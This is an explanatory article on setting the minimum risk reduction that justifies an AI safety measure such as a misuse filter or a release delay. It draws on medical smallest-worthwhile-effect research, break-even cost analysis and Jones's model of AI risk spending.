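# Setting the minimum risk reduction that justifies adopting an AI safety measure

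## What a minimum worthwhile risk reduction is

The minimum worthwhile risk reduction is the smallest fall in the chance of a harm for which a person or organisation would accept a safety measure, given its costs and side effects. In artificial intelligence, a safety measure is anything a system's developer or deployer adds to make harm less likely or less severe, such as a filter against misuse, an outside audit or a delay for further testing. Each measure takes money or time, or makes the system less useful. Practitioners, meaning the people who choose, build, test and oversee these measures, therefore need some idea of how much risk a measure must remove to be worth adopting.

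Suppose a developer is considering adding a filter to its general chatbot to stop people from getting help with biological weapons. The filter will catch some of them, but it will also turn away, say, one in two hundred of the students, nurses and laboratory staff who ask ordinary questions about pathogens. Even if everyone agrees that the filter lowers the risk, that isn't enough to justify adding it, because refusing every question about biology would lower the risk further and the developer doesn't want to do that. The developer has to decide how large a reduction in risk would make up for the refusals.

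### Absolute and relative reductions

Setting a minimum risk reduction requires a baseline risk, p₀, which is the chance of the harm over a stated period if the developer does not add the filter. The chance with the filter is p₁. The absolute reduction is p₀ − p₁, in percentage points or events per thousand. The relative reduction is that difference as a share of the baseline, (p₀ − p₁) / p₀.

Suppose the filter lowers the chance of a serious misuse incident over a year from 2 percent to 1 percent. The relative reduction is 50 percent and the absolute reduction is one percentage point. In a second case, the filter lowers the chance from 0.002 percent to 0.001 percent. The relative reduction is still 50 percent, but the absolute reduction is a thousand times smaller. Over 100,000 such years, the filter would prevent about 1,000 incidents in the first case and one in the second. If the incidents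 are equally bad and the filter turns away equally many students and nurses in both cases, a developer could sensibly want it in the first case and refuse it in the second.

So "at least half" is an incomplete answer to the question of how much a filter must remove. Suppose the developer settles instead on an absolute minimum of 0.1 percentage points. With a baseline of 2 percent, a filter that cuts the risk by a twentieth is good enough. With a baseline of 0.002 percent, even a perfect filter removes only a fiftieth of what the developer asked for, and better engineering cannot help. In general an absolute minimum of m amounts to a relative minimum of m / p₀, and where m is larger than p₀ no measure can reach it. (For a much worse harm the developer would set m lower.)

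Drug trials with similar relative risk reductions can have quite different absolute reductions. *Relative risk reduction is not enough* (Zaitoon, Abdul-Ghani and DeFronzo, 2026) compares three trials in which a diabetes drug lowered the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths by an estimated 20 to 22 percent relative to placebo. The absolute reductions were 1.0 percentage point over about 16 months, 1.9 points over about 19 months and 2.5 points at 30 months. These differences don't necessarily mean that one drug is better than another, because the trials enrolled people at different baseline risk and followed them for different lengths of time. A stated minimum should therefore include the period it covers, since reducing risk by one point over a year is a different requirement from reducing it by one point over five years.

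Relative figures are still useful because, as Zaitoon and colleagues note, they usually carry over from one population to another better than absolute ones do. The sensible way to estimate a person's benefit is therefore to multiply the relative effect from a trial by that person's own baseline risk. A developer could do the same with the relative effect from tests of the filter and a baseline from another source. This is less reliable for a filter, because one that stops half of all careless amateurs may stop hardly any determined experts. But costs and benefits must be in absolute terms before anyone can weigh them against each other. The same paper describes a trial of aspirin for people with diabetes, in which the drug prevented serious vascular events in 1.1 percent of patients and caused major bleeding in 0.9 percent. A relative figure for either effect would not have shown how close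 the two were.

People who hear only the relative figure also tend to want the measure more. In the survey behind *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68 percent of primary care physicians said they would take a drug to halve their ten-year risk of cardiovascular death. Only 18 percent said they would take one to raise their chance of avoiding such a death from 98 to 99 percent, which is the same effect. The second question switched from a relative to an absolute figure and also from dying to not dying, so the survey can't show which change affected the answers. But the systematic review that *Comparison between the standard and a new alternative format* draws on suggests that the relative figure has an influence, because health professionals, policy-makers and consumers perceived relative reductions as larger and more persuasive than absolute reductions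 of the same effect.

### What people confuse it with

A capability threshold is a level of ability in a model, such as being able to give real help to someone building a weapon, at which its developer should add precautions. The developer still has to work out whether a particular filter reduces risk enough to justify its refusals.

A risk limit is the most risk that may remain once safety measures are in place. Suppose the limit is 0.5 percent a year and the minimum worthwhile reduction for the filter is 0.1 percentage points. A filter that cuts the risk from 2 percent to 1 percent achieves ten times the minimum reduction, but the remaining risk is still double the limit. If the risk started at 0.4 percent, the developer would already be under the limit, but a filter that cut it to 0.2 percent would still be worth adding. A developer can apply both standards, and meeting one doesn't guarantee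 meeting the other.

Statistical significance concerns the evidence for an effect. A result is significant when chance alone would seldom produce a difference that large. With enough test prompts, a developer can show that a new filter stops one more harmful request in a thousand than the old one did, but the new filter may still not be worth installing. Innocenti argues in *Interpreting clinical relevance in chronic low back pain trials* that how much a difference matters is a value judgement, which a significance test cannot settle.

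The smallest change a person can notice is an unusable standard for risk, because nobody feels a fall in yearly risk from 2 percent to 1 percent. A developer that waited to notice the benefit would reject nearly every protection against rare disasters. Even when people notice a change, they may not find it worth the trouble. Researchers have estimated that the smallest improvement that matters to patients on one 100-point scale of shoulder function is between 13.5 and 28 points. In *The smallest worthwhile effect on pain and function for rotator cuff repair*, the 56 participants considered the surgery worthwhile only if it gave them at least 28 points more than a lesser operation or no operation would, which is the top of the earlier range.

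### From important differences to worthwhile effects

Medical researchers took some time to separate those last two ideas. *Defining score interpretation thresholds for clinical outcome assessments* (Flood, Clarke and colleagues, 2025) traces the phrase "minimal clinically important difference" to a 1987 paper by Guyatt and colleagues on questionnaires that patients fill in about their own health. Two years later, Jaeschke, Singer and Guyatt gave the definition people still quote: the smallest difference in score that patients perceive as a benefit and that would, "in the absence of troublesome side effects and excessive cost", call for a change in their care.

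That last clause sets aside side effects and cost, which someone deciding on a treatment has to weigh. (One later review attributes to the 1989 paper a version that omits side effects and cost and adds a reference to the clinician's judgement.) In *Sufficiently Important Difference*, Barrett, Brown and colleagues (2005) asked instead for the smallest benefit, as patients value it, that would justify a treatment's costs, risks and other harms. They proposed to find it by having people trade benefits off against harms.

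"Smallest worthwhile effect" is a later name for much the same idea, and the minimum worthwhile reduction applies that idea to the chance of a harm. In *Using the benefit-harm trade-off method to determine the smallest worthwhile effect*, Tranter, Glinsky and colleagues (2024) say a useful estimate must reflect mainly the patient's view, concern one specific treatment, and describe what the treatment adds beyond what would have happened anyway. Most older estimates don't meet these conditions. In *A critical review of methods used to determine the smallest worthwhile effect*, Ferreira, Herbert and colleagues (2012) collected 129 estimates for treatments of low back pain and found that most came from methods that didn't consider a particular treatment or compare having it with going without.

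The medical work fits AI imperfectly. Much of it concerns scores for pain, strength or function, but a misuse incident either happens or doesn't. *Interpretation of statistical findings in randomised trials*, a survey of statisticians, notes a lack of research on minimums for yes-or-no outcomes. Patients also bear most of a treatment's burden and get most of its benefit, whereas an AI filter mostly inconveniences people other than those it protects, so it isn't obvious whose view should replace the patient's.

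### Why every measure needs its own minimum

The minimum differs from one measure to another because its definition includes each measure's drawbacks. Ferreira, Herbert and colleagues (2013), in *The smallest worthwhile effect of nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs and physiotherapy*, asked people with chronic back pain about both treatments. The median answer was that the drugs would have to bring 30 percent more improvement in pain than no treatment, and physiotherapy 20 percent more. This difference is what one would expect if people were taking side effects and effort into account, but the evidence for it is modest, because the answers overlapped a good deal and the two medians for disability were equal. Harvey, Glinsky and Chu (2026), in *The Early and Intensive Motor Training for Spinal Cord Injury Trial*, state more generally that no outcome has a universal smallest worthwhile effect.

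A filter that refuses one legitimate question in two hundred needs a larger minimum risk reduction than a filter that refuses one in ten thousand, and a three-month delay needs a different minimum again, even if all three guard against the same misuse. The risk reduction should be measured against the alternative, so if the developer already runs one filter, only the risk that a second filter removes on top of the first can justify the second filter's refusals.

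The developer should also fix the minimum before it sees how well the filter performs. Chen, Glinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of 10,000 voluntary contractions over 8 weeks*, tested a very repetitive form of muscle training in people with spinal cord injury. They decided in advance that the training would have to add one point on a 13-point strength scale to be worthwhile. It added 0.4 points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.5 to 1.4. If they had chosen the minimum afterwards, they could have set it at 0.3 points and called the average result worthwhile, or at 1.5 and ruled out a worthwhile effect. They acknowledge that one point is somewhat arbitrary and that others may disagree with it, but the result could not have influenced their choice.

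Even careful people face this temptation. In Harvey and colleagues' later, larger trial, 14 of the 18 assessors who answered a survey expected the extra training to make patients stronger, but it did not. An AI developer also has money at stake, and it may have reasons to want a filter to fail the test as well as to pass it.

The minimum depends on how many legitimate requests a filter blocks, but the first good evidence of that will often come from the same test that shows how much misuse the filter stops. The developer can set a minimum for each plausible rate of refusing legitimate requests before running the test. If the rate turns out worse than hoped, the minimum rises by an amount chosen in advance.

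### Beliefs and values

Any such minimum depends on beliefs about the risk, beliefs about the measure, and values. The beliefs about the risk are how likely the harm is without the measure and how much damage it would do. The beliefs about the measure include how many legitimate users it turns away and what it costs to run. *The Effect of Alternative Summary Statistics for Communicating Risk Reduction on Decisions* defines values as the relative importance of an intervention's desirable and undesirable effects. A developer could put all three on one scale and find the break-even reduction, at which the expected harm avoided equals the measure's drawbacks. It could instead just ask people for their judgement, but that requires the same inputs.

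The minimum should be set independently of how much the filter will probably achieve. The expected effect is a forecast to compare with the minimum once both exist, but people do confuse the two. Parker and Cook's *The importance of clinical importance when determining the target difference* responds to a proposal that researchers planning the size of a trial should consider only realistic differences, not important ones. Whatever the merits of that proposal for planning trials, a practitioner who names a tenth as the minimum because they expect a filter to cut misuse by a tenth has not established whether a tenth would be enough to justify adopting it.

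Evidence can resolve a disagreement about beliefs, but not necessarily one about values, so it helps to know which kind of disagreement it is. Tranter and colleagues asked 40 patients and 37 physiotherapists how much strength an extra twelve hours of training a week, for ten weeks, would have to add to be worthwhile. The patients' median answer was 3 points on a 100-point scale and the physiotherapists' was 9. Part of the gap may come from the method, because the patients were interviewed about their own case and the physiotherapists moved a slider for five imaginary patients. The rest could come from different beliefs or different values. If the physiotherapists overestimated how hard patients find the training, then showing them how well the patients in the trial tolerated it should lower their answer. That evidence won't change their answer if they already know how patients find the training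 and would rather spend those twelve hours on something else.

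## Calculating the minimum from costs and harms

If a developer can put a money figure on a measure's drawbacks and another on the harm, it can calculate the break-even reduction. Let C be what the measure costs in a year, side effects included, and L the loss if the harm occurs. Without the measure, the expected loss is p₀ × L, the chance of the harm multiplied by its size. With the measure, the expected loss falls to p₁ × L but somebody also has to bear C. The two options come out equal when

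p₀ × L = p₁ × L + C

so the break-even absolute reduction, p₀ − p₁, is C / L. Dividing that by the baseline gives the break-even relative reduction, C / (p₀ × L).

Suppose, with invented figures, that the biology filter costs $15 million a year to run and refuses one in 200 of 50 million legitimate questions. Those 250,000 refusals cost users about $20 each in time and trouble, or $5 million in total, so C is $20 million. Suppose also that a serious misuse incident would do $10 billion of damage and, without the filter, has a 1 percent chance of happening in a year. The break-even absolute reduction is $20 million / $10 billion, or 0.2 percentage points. The expected loss without the filter is $100 million a year, so the break-even relative reduction is 20 percent.

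The absolute figure doesn't depend on the baseline, so a developer who doesn't know how likely misuse is can still calculate that the filter must remove 0.2 points. But if tests show only the filter's relative effect, the developer needs the baseline to know whether the filter removes that much.

Most of the uncertainty is usually in the baseline and the loss, and the answer is very sensitive to both. For a measure that costs $20 million a year, the break-even relative reductions are:

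| Loss if the harm occurs | Baseline 0.1% a year | Baseline 1% a year | Baseline 5% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | impossible | impossible | 40% |
| $10 billion | impossible | 20% | 4% |
| $100 billion | 20% | 2% | 0.4% |

"Impossible" means that the measure costs more than the whole expected loss, so even a perfect version would not be worth its price. (Very large losses with very small probabilities raise problems of their own.)

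When incidents vary in size, the developer should set L to the average loss from the incidents that the measure would prevent, which may be quite different from the average loss from all incidents. If nine incidents in ten would cost $1 billion and the tenth would cost $91 billion, the average is $10 billion. A filter that stops only careless amateurs might prevent only the $1 billion incidents. L for that filter would be $1 billion and the minimum would be 2 percentage points, ten times the minimum calculated from the $10 billion average.

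*Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that nobody can list everything that might go wrong with frontier AI (the most capable systems), let alone give each event a probability. It proposes that, over several rounds, people imagine catastrophes in a structured way and analysts then assign losses and probabilities to them. This would give a developer figures for the formula, but only for the catastrophes somebody thought of. If the measure also protects against others, the calculated minimum will be too high.

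### The treatment threshold in medicine

Doctors often have to decide whether to treat a patient who may not have the disease. In 1975 the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer published a formula for this. Suppose treatment gives a person with the disease a net benefit B and causes harm H to a person without it. If the probability of disease is p, treating is better on average when p × B is larger than (1 − p) × H, which happens when p is above H / (B + H). If the benefit is 19 times the harm, the threshold is 1/20, or 5 percent, so a doctor can be right to treat a patient who probably doesn't have the disease.

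This is the same trade-off as the break-even reduction. Pauker and Kassirer solve for the probability at which a treatment with a known effect becomes worthwhile, while the break-even calculation solves for the effect needed at a known probability. If the filter removes a share r of the risk, then in a year that would otherwise have had an incident, it saves r × L on average and costs C, so B is r × L − C. In any other year it only costs C, so H is C. Putting these into H / (B + H) gives a threshold of C / (r × L). For a filter that halves the risk, with the same costs and losses as before, the threshold is 0.4 percent. Halving a risk of 0.4 percent removes 0.2 percentage points, which matches the break-even reduction.

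The threshold is more convenient when a developer knows more about the filter than about the risk, which is common. The developer can test how many harmful requests the filter stops, but can only guess how many people would otherwise have done serious damage. With the threshold, it only has to decide whether the chance of an incident is above or below 0.4 percent a year. People who disagree about whether the chance is 2 percent or 10 percent can still agree that the filter is worth adding.

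In 1980 Pauker and Kassirer extended the method to tests. Testing is worthwhile only when the probability of disease is in a middle range, where the result could change the doctor's decision. Below that range the doctor should neither test nor treat, and above it the doctor should treat without testing. A developer could apply the same reasoning when deciding whether to do another month of safety testing.

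### Break-even analysis in government

Governments use break-even analysis when they can't estimate what a policy will achieve. For example, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis of a new border check would require knowing how many terrorist attacks the check will prevent, which nobody does. But an analyst can calculate how many attacks it would have to prevent to cover its cost, and officials can judge whether that number is plausible. Circular A-4, which the White House budget office issued to US regulators in 2003, recommends break-even analysis where important benefits can't be quantified.

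When the benefit is fewer deaths, the calculation needs a money value for a life. Economists get one from what people will pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying. The newsletter Platypus Economics gives the example of 100,000 people who would each pay $100 to cut their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average. The "value of a statistical life" is therefore $10 million, which is about the figure US agencies use. It is not the amount anyone would pay to save a specific person.

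The same newsletter estimates that airbags cost Americans about $6 billion a year and save about 5,000 lives. If a life is valued at $10 million, airbags break even at 600 lives saved a year. The estimate of lives saved could be eight times too high and airbags would still be worth their cost, so a regulator wouldn't need a very good estimate to approve them.

Passing this test only means a measure is better than doing nothing. A measure that costs $9 million for each life it saves would pass, but the same money spent on something as cost-effective as airbags, at $1.2 million a life, would save seven people. An organisation with a fixed safety budget should therefore compare measures with each other as well as with the break-even figure. The break-even test also gives a dollar of cost and a dollar of harm equal weight, whereas some regulators give harm more.

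RAND, a US research institute, applied this approach to AI in an October 2025 report by Brian Jackson and David Frelinger on preparing for AI disasters. According to RAND, the report examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs. Jackson (2026) writes in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that the report drew on past cyber incidents, accidents and natural disasters to describe possible AI incidents costing from millions of dollars to billions or more.

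The minimum varies widely across that range. A measure that costs $20 million a year must reduce the annual chance of a $10 billion incident by at least 0.2 percentage points. For a $50 million incident, the minimum is 40 points, which is impossible if the chance is below 40 percent to begin with. But Jackson thinks that damaging incidents may become a regular occurrence with AI, and that many moderate ones could add up to a very large cost. If there were ten $50 million incidents a year, the measure would have to prevent 4 percent of them, or an average of 0.4 a year. For frequent harms, the formula should therefore use the expected number of incidents instead of the chance of one.

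RAND's *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security*, published in March 2026, examines a national research programme rather than separate measures. According to a summary on Society Speaks, a public discussion site, it uses break-even analysis to test whether such a programme could be justified under a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs. Break-even analysis suits research because nobody can say beforehand how much risk the research will remove. It may also produce nothing, so the minimum has to apply to the average result. If a programme has a one in four chance of working, it must remove at least four times the break-even reduction when it works.

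### Jones's calculation for catastrophic risk

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, used the value of a statistical life to estimate what a society should pay to lower the chance that AI kills everyone. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person. GDP per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so eliminating that 1 percent risk would be worth more than the country's annual output. If the danger is 10 to 20 years away, the country could spread the payment over that period, at 5 to 10 percent of GDP a year.

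Jones compares this with the Covid-19 pandemic, when Americans facing a mortality risk of about 0.3 percent gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP. Four percent of GDP is $3,400 a person. If a life is valued at $10 million, spending that much breaks even when it cuts the risk of death by 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of the 0.3 percent risk. He admits there is little sense that 4 percent was the right amount. Still, the comparison shows that people will accept large costs to avoid a risk well below 1 percent.

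It is less clear that the value of a statistical life applies to risks this large. Someone who would pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death need not be willing to pay a thousand times as much, $100,000, to avoid a 1 in 100 chance. They may not have $100,000, and each further dollar they give up hurts more than the one before. Jones allows for this in his full model, where giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it.

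The model also includes how well the spending works, which the simple calculation leaves out. Some share of the risk, φ, can be removed by spending and the rest can't. Each year's worth of GDP that the society spends removes a fraction ξ of whatever removable risk is left. If δ₀ is the risk without any spending and the society spends n years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

(1 − φ) × δ₀ + φ × δ₀ × (1 − ξ)ⁿ

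In the main case, the risk is 1 percent over ten years and half of it is removable. Spending a year's GDP removes half of the removable risk that remains, so the first year's worth removes 0.25 percentage points and the second only 0.125. The society should keep spending until the last dollar buys a dollar's worth of safety. If even the first dollar buys less than that, it should spend nothing.

Jones finds that the best level of spending in the main case is 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations, drawing the risk from between 0 and 2 percent and varying the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP a year across these runs. It was at least 1 percent in about two thirds of them and zero in a third, mostly because the risk was small or spending did little to reduce it. None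 of these calculations include the value of future generations.

But the main result fails the break-even test. Spending 15.8 percent of income for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of income. The model treats income as equal to consumption, about $56,000 per person per year, so the total is roughly $88,000. If a life is valued at $10 million, that spending breaks even at a risk reduction of 0.88 percentage points, but it achieves only 0.33. The paper values removing the entire 1 percent risk at only 1.2 years of income, after allowing for ageing and discounting over the ten years, so it can't be right to spend 1.58 years of income to remove a third of that risk.

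The trouble seems to be a mismatch of units, which shows up in the paper's rule for when to spend nothing. Under that rule, the best amount is zero when

ξ × T × W < 1

where T is the length of the period in years and W is what removing all the removable risk would be worth, in years of income. In the main case ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6, so the product is 3 and spending looks well worthwhile. It would fall below 1 if the removable share or the effectiveness of spending were five times smaller, or if the risk were 0.1 percent. But ξ is already the effect of one year's income and W is already in years of income, so a year's income buys about ξ × W years' worth of safety, however long the period is. Without the factor of ten the product is 0.3, and the best amount in the main case is zero.

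The general argument survives this better than the percentages do. With the units corrected, the 8.3 percent of GDP that Jones reports for a risk of 0.5 percent becomes the answer for a risk of 5 percent. He cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Someone who accepts those estimates for the coming decade, and his other assumptions, should still want to spend a great deal. Someone who puts the risk at 1 percent should want safety work that is more effective than the model assumes before paying for it, or should count future people too. (In one variant he values future people enough to triple what is at stake, which would justify some spending even at 1 percent.)

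So the case depends more on the risk than he has suggested in public. In January 2026 he told Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2026) that even a 1 percent probability justifies economically large action. At 1 percent, whether large spending is justified depends on how much risk it removes, which is the least certain input. Platypus Economics notes that he has since gone on leave from Stanford to work at Anthropic, an AI developer, and that he wrote the paper before the move.

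### Measures that overlap

The model's diminishing returns also appear when a developer combines safety measures. Suppose the baseline misuse risk is 1 percent and two filters each halve the risk that reaches them. The first removes 0.5 percentage points and the second removes 0.25, leaving a risk of 0.25 percent. A team that assessed each filter separately against the original baseline would credit each with 0.5 points and wrongly conclude that together they eliminate the risk.

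Now suppose each filter costs $30 million a year and an incident would still cost $10 billion, so each filter must remove at least 0.3 points to break even. Whichever filter is installed first meets that minimum, and the other doesn't. Together they cost $60 million a year and remove 0.75 points, more than the 0.6 they need to break even, so a developer that considered them only as a package would buy both. But the net gain is $20 million a year with one filter and $15 million with two, so the second isn't worth adding.

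If the filters differ in cost or effect, the developer shouldn't decide which one to keep by the order in which they were proposed. It can compare the net gain from each filter alone, from both and from neither, and choose the best option. With ten possible measures there are 1,024 combinations, so in practice the developer would probably start with the measure that gives the largest net gain and add others until the next one adds no net gain, although this can miss a good pair.

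Two filters that each halve the risk alone won't necessarily cut it to a quarter when used together. If both catch the same clumsy requests, the second may remove almost none of the remaining risk. But if they also refuse the same legitimate questions, the second adds few new refusals, so the minimum risk reduction needed to justify it is lower. Some measures are worth more together than separately. For example, banning users whom a filter has flagged achieves nothing without the filter, and may make the filter much more effective. The only way to find out how measures interact is to test them together.

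### Costs and harms that fall on different people

The formula counts all costs and losses, no matter who bears them, but the person who decides may count only some. If the developer in the first example ignored the $5 million that refusals cost its users, its minimum would drop from 0.2 to 0.15 percentage points. Ignoring the harm to outsiders changes the minimum much more, and raises it. Suppose a $10 billion incident would cost the developer only $500 million, in lawsuits and lost business. If the developer counted only that loss, a $20 million filter would have to reduce the risk by 4 percentage points, compared with 0.2 when everyone's losses are counted. No filter could meet that minimum, because the risk is only 1 percent to begin with.

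Jones makes a similar point about AI companies in general. Their choices have huge effects on outsiders, and he thinks the outcome is almost certainly inefficient without intervention. He raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research. Making the developer liable for more of the damage would also bring its minimum closer to society's, provided it could pay.

Even a developer that wants to count its users' costs may not know them. The $20 per refusal is the least certain number in the example. If each refusal cost $100 instead, the total cost of the filter would double to $40 million, and the minimum would double too. An average also doesn't show the rare refusal that matters a great deal, such as one that delays a nurse's answer about a dangerous infection. If a life is valued at $10 million, one extra death a year from refusals would add 0.1 points to the minimum.

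Adding everything up does not make the result fair to the students and nurses whose requests the filter refuses. Jackson acknowledges that some people may get the benefits of AI while others bear the costs, though he sets this problem aside in his scenarios. A developer could accompany the total with a list of who gains and who loses, and try to make refusals less burdensome for those who lose most.

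The cost of a delay is hard to measure because postponed benefits are not always lost. Suppose a new model would be worth $400 million a year to its users for four years, until a successor replaces it. If the developer delays the model by three months and the successor still arrives on schedule, users lose $100 million. If the successor is also delayed by three months, users get the same four years of benefits later, which costs them only about $18 million at a discount rate of 5 percent a year. With a possible loss of $10 billion, the minimum risk reduction that justifies the delay is 1 percentage point in the first case and less than 0.2 percentage points in the second.

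Some benefits lost to a delay are never recovered. If the model would help doctors save 1,000 lives a year, a three-month delay would lose 250 lives, valued at $2.5 billion. To justify that loss, the delay would have to cut the risk of a $10 billion incident by 25 percentage points, but the risk of a catastrophe that would kill a million people by only 0.025 percentage points. Jones reports that his earlier work on AI and growth found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality. His spending model doesn't include harm from delay, because it assumes that AI will arrive anyway and that safety work doesn't slow it down.

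The loss from a delay also depends on how much people value getting richer. Platypus Economics describes a scenario in which AI brings 10 percent growth a year with a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe. After 40 years, people would be about 45 times richer, but there would be a one in three chance that the catastrophe had happened. The gamble is worth taking if every 10 percent rise in income is equally valuable, however rich people already are. But if extra wealth eventually stops improving life much, the gamble is a bad one, and slowing down does far less harm than the lost output suggests.

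A delay postpones harm as well as benefits. Nobody can misuse a model during the three months before its release, but that shouldn't count as a risk reduction if the same misuse will happen three months later. The reduction comes from what the developer fixes in the meantime, or what others do to prepare. Postponed benefits and postponed harm should be treated the same way, since counting only the benefits as lost will make every delay look bad, and counting only the harm as avoided will make every delay look good.

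One response to this uncertainty is to prefer measures that cost little. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* addresses the risks of using AI to automate AI research. It treats it as uncertain whether the benefits of pacing this work outweigh the downsides, so it favors policies that, according to IFP's site, barely slow the spread of existing AI and have some benefit even if the feared risks never appear. When C is close to zero, the minimum is too, so people can agree on such a policy without agreeing on the risk. But this approach would also exclude an expensive measure, such as a long delay, that reduced risk enough to justify its cost.

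## Asking practitioners for the smallest reduction they would accept

The break-even formula needs a money figure for every cost and every loss. People who can't put a price on a refused question or a human life may still know whether they would accept a particular filter, given its drawbacks. Medical researchers have several ways of asking about choices like this to find the smallest benefit a person would accept, and a developer could use them with its own staff, outside experts or users.

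### The benefit-harm trade-off method

In a benefit-harm trade-off interview, the interviewer describes the harm, states how likely it is without the treatment, and lists the treatment's burdens. The interviewer then asks whether the respondent would accept the treatment for a benefit of a given size, lowering the benefit after a yes or raising it after a no until the answer switches. The respondent's minimum lies between the smallest benefit they accepted and the largest they refused.

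For the biology filter, the interviewer might say that the chance of a serious misuse incident this year is 10 in 1,000, describe the filter's cost and refusals, and ask whether the respondent would add it if it cut the chance to 5 in 1,000. If the respondent says yes, the interviewer might next offer a cut to 7 in 1,000. If the respondent says no to that, the smallest reduction they would accept is between 3 and 5 in 1,000.

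*The smallest worthwhile effect on pain and function for rotator cuff repair* reports an online version of this method. The participants were 56 Australians aged 45 to 75 who had had shoulder pain for at least six months. They read about the operation's costs, risks and inconveniences, and were told that the alternative, either a lesser operation or no surgery, would improve their symptoms by 20 percent within six months. They were first asked whether the repair would be worthwhile if it cured them completely. Those who said yes named the extra improvement they would need on top of the 20 percent, and the survey then lowered that figure by 10 points at a time until they no longer wanted the surgery.

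The median answer was an extra 40 percent, whichever alternative people compared the repair with. But about a third of them would not have the repair even for a complete recovery. The researchers left these people out, so the two medians rest on 36 and 34 answers. Counting them as people who need more than surgery can give would raise both medians to about 60 percent. (How to combine such different answers is a problem of its own.)

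The study was also the first to check whether people give the same answer twice, with 25 participants repeating the survey a week later. Agreement between their first and second answers was 0.76 for one comparison and 0.60 for the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. With so few people, the 95 percent confidence interval for the lower score ran from 0.23 to 0.82, so the method could be fairly reliable or quite unreliable.

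*Public acceptance and expectations for Lecanemab* (Tajika, Omae and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 658 members of the Japanese public about a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease. The drug's burdens included an infusion every two weeks, regular brain scans, possible swelling or small bleeds in the brain, and a cost to the patient of up to 144,000 yen ($960) a year. Respondents learned that 50 in 100 patients keep their cognitive function for a year without the drug. They were first offered a drug that preserved it in all 100, and later offers lowered or raised that number until the survey had found the smallest number each person would accept, to within 5 patients in 100.

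The median respondent wanted the drug to help 15 more patients in 100, but in the trial that the researchers used, it helped about 8 more. As with the shoulder surgery, many people refused at every level of benefit offered. Even if the drug worked for everyone, 21 percent would refuse it in at least one of the survey's two scenarios.

The opposite answer surprised the researchers more. In the first round, about a third of respondents said they would take the drug even if it had no effect. Four months later the researchers asked these people the same questions again, without telling them why. Of the 204 who replied, 93 no longer accepted a useless drug, so some of the original answers were probably careless or confused. The other 111 gave the same answer again, and most of them had reasons for it.

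### Surveys of guideline panels

Panels that write medical guidelines have to judge what patients would want, often without good surveys of patients. *A novel framework for incorporating patient values and preferences* (Zeng, Helsingen and colleagues, 2023) introduces a survey to help panels make this judgment. Panel members, who include clinicians, methodologists and patients, see a stated number of events prevented per thousand people. They then estimate how many patients would consider that number important and how many trivial. The six possible answers range from "all or almost all" patients (over 90 percent) finding it important to all or almost all finding it trivial, with a bare majority either way in the middle.

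The numbers alternate between high and low, an approach known as "ping-pong". Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Blood Activating and Stasis Removing Chinese Patent Medicine in Perioperative Period*, plan to use it for medicines given around the time of a procedure that opens blocked heart arteries. Their experts will consider a medicine that prevents 1 event per 1,000 patients, such as a major cardiac event, and then 20, 3, 15, 5, 10, 8 and 12. Suppose an expert believes that most patients would start to find the reduction important at 9 per 1,000:

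| Events prevented per 1,000 | Expert's answer | Where the minimum must lie |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | trivial | above 1 |
| 20 | important | 1 to 20 |
| 3 | trivial | 3 to 20 |
| 15 | important | 3 to 15 |
| 5 | trivial | 5 to 15 |
| 10 | important | 5 to 10 |
| 8 | trivial | 8 to 10 |
| 12 | important | 8 to 10 |

The last question doesn't narrow the range for this expert, but it would for someone whose minimum was 11. It also works as a check, because an expert who calls 10 important and 12 trivial has probably misread something. The sequence can't locate a minimum above 20 or distinguish someone whose minimum is 0.5 from someone who would accept any reduction.

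This type of survey doesn't produce a minimum worthwhile reduction if it leaves out the burdens. Cao and colleagues' question covers the events prevented but not the medicine's side effects, which the experts will judge separately. The guideline also leaves out cost. *EAES Clinical Practice Guideline 2026 Protocol* (Huo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) makes the omission explicit. Its panel will compare treatments for achalasia, a swallowing disorder, and say how many deaths per 1,000 would matter to patients if death within 30 days "was the ONLY OUTCOME".

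If practitioners are asked only whether a risk reduction is important, their answer doesn't account for the burden of the measure that achieves it. For example, if an AI developer asked its staff whether preventing 1 misuse incident in 1,000 years was important, nearly all of them might say yes, however many legitimate questions the filter refused. The smallest reduction they call important is therefore at best a lower bound on the reduction needed to justify the measure. A reduction too small for people to care about can't justify any burden, but one they do care about may still be too small to justify the burden of a particular measure.

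Panels can also give suspiciously uniform answers. For a guideline on preventing hernias beside a stoma (a surgical opening in the abdomen), *Update Systematic Review, Meta-Analysis and GRADE Assessment of the Evidence* reports that the panel's median threshold was 50 per 1,000 for a diagnosed hernia, a serious complication and surgery to repair a hernia. Patients probably don't think a hernia found on examination is exactly as important as one that needs an operation. Panel members may have picked a round number. A list of options can have a similar effect. In the achalasia survey, the lowest option for deaths is 5 per 1,000, so anyone who thinks 1 per 1,000 matters has to write it in.

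Zeng and colleagues also describe a version that includes burdens. A panel on bowel cancer screening read how often a colonoscopy causes bleeding or tears the bowel. Its members then estimated how many adults would choose screening if it prevented 1, 15, 5 or 10 deaths per 1,000 over 15 years. This method asks people to weigh benefits and harms on behalf of others. It suits AI better, since most of the people a filter protects or blocks will never be surveyed about it.

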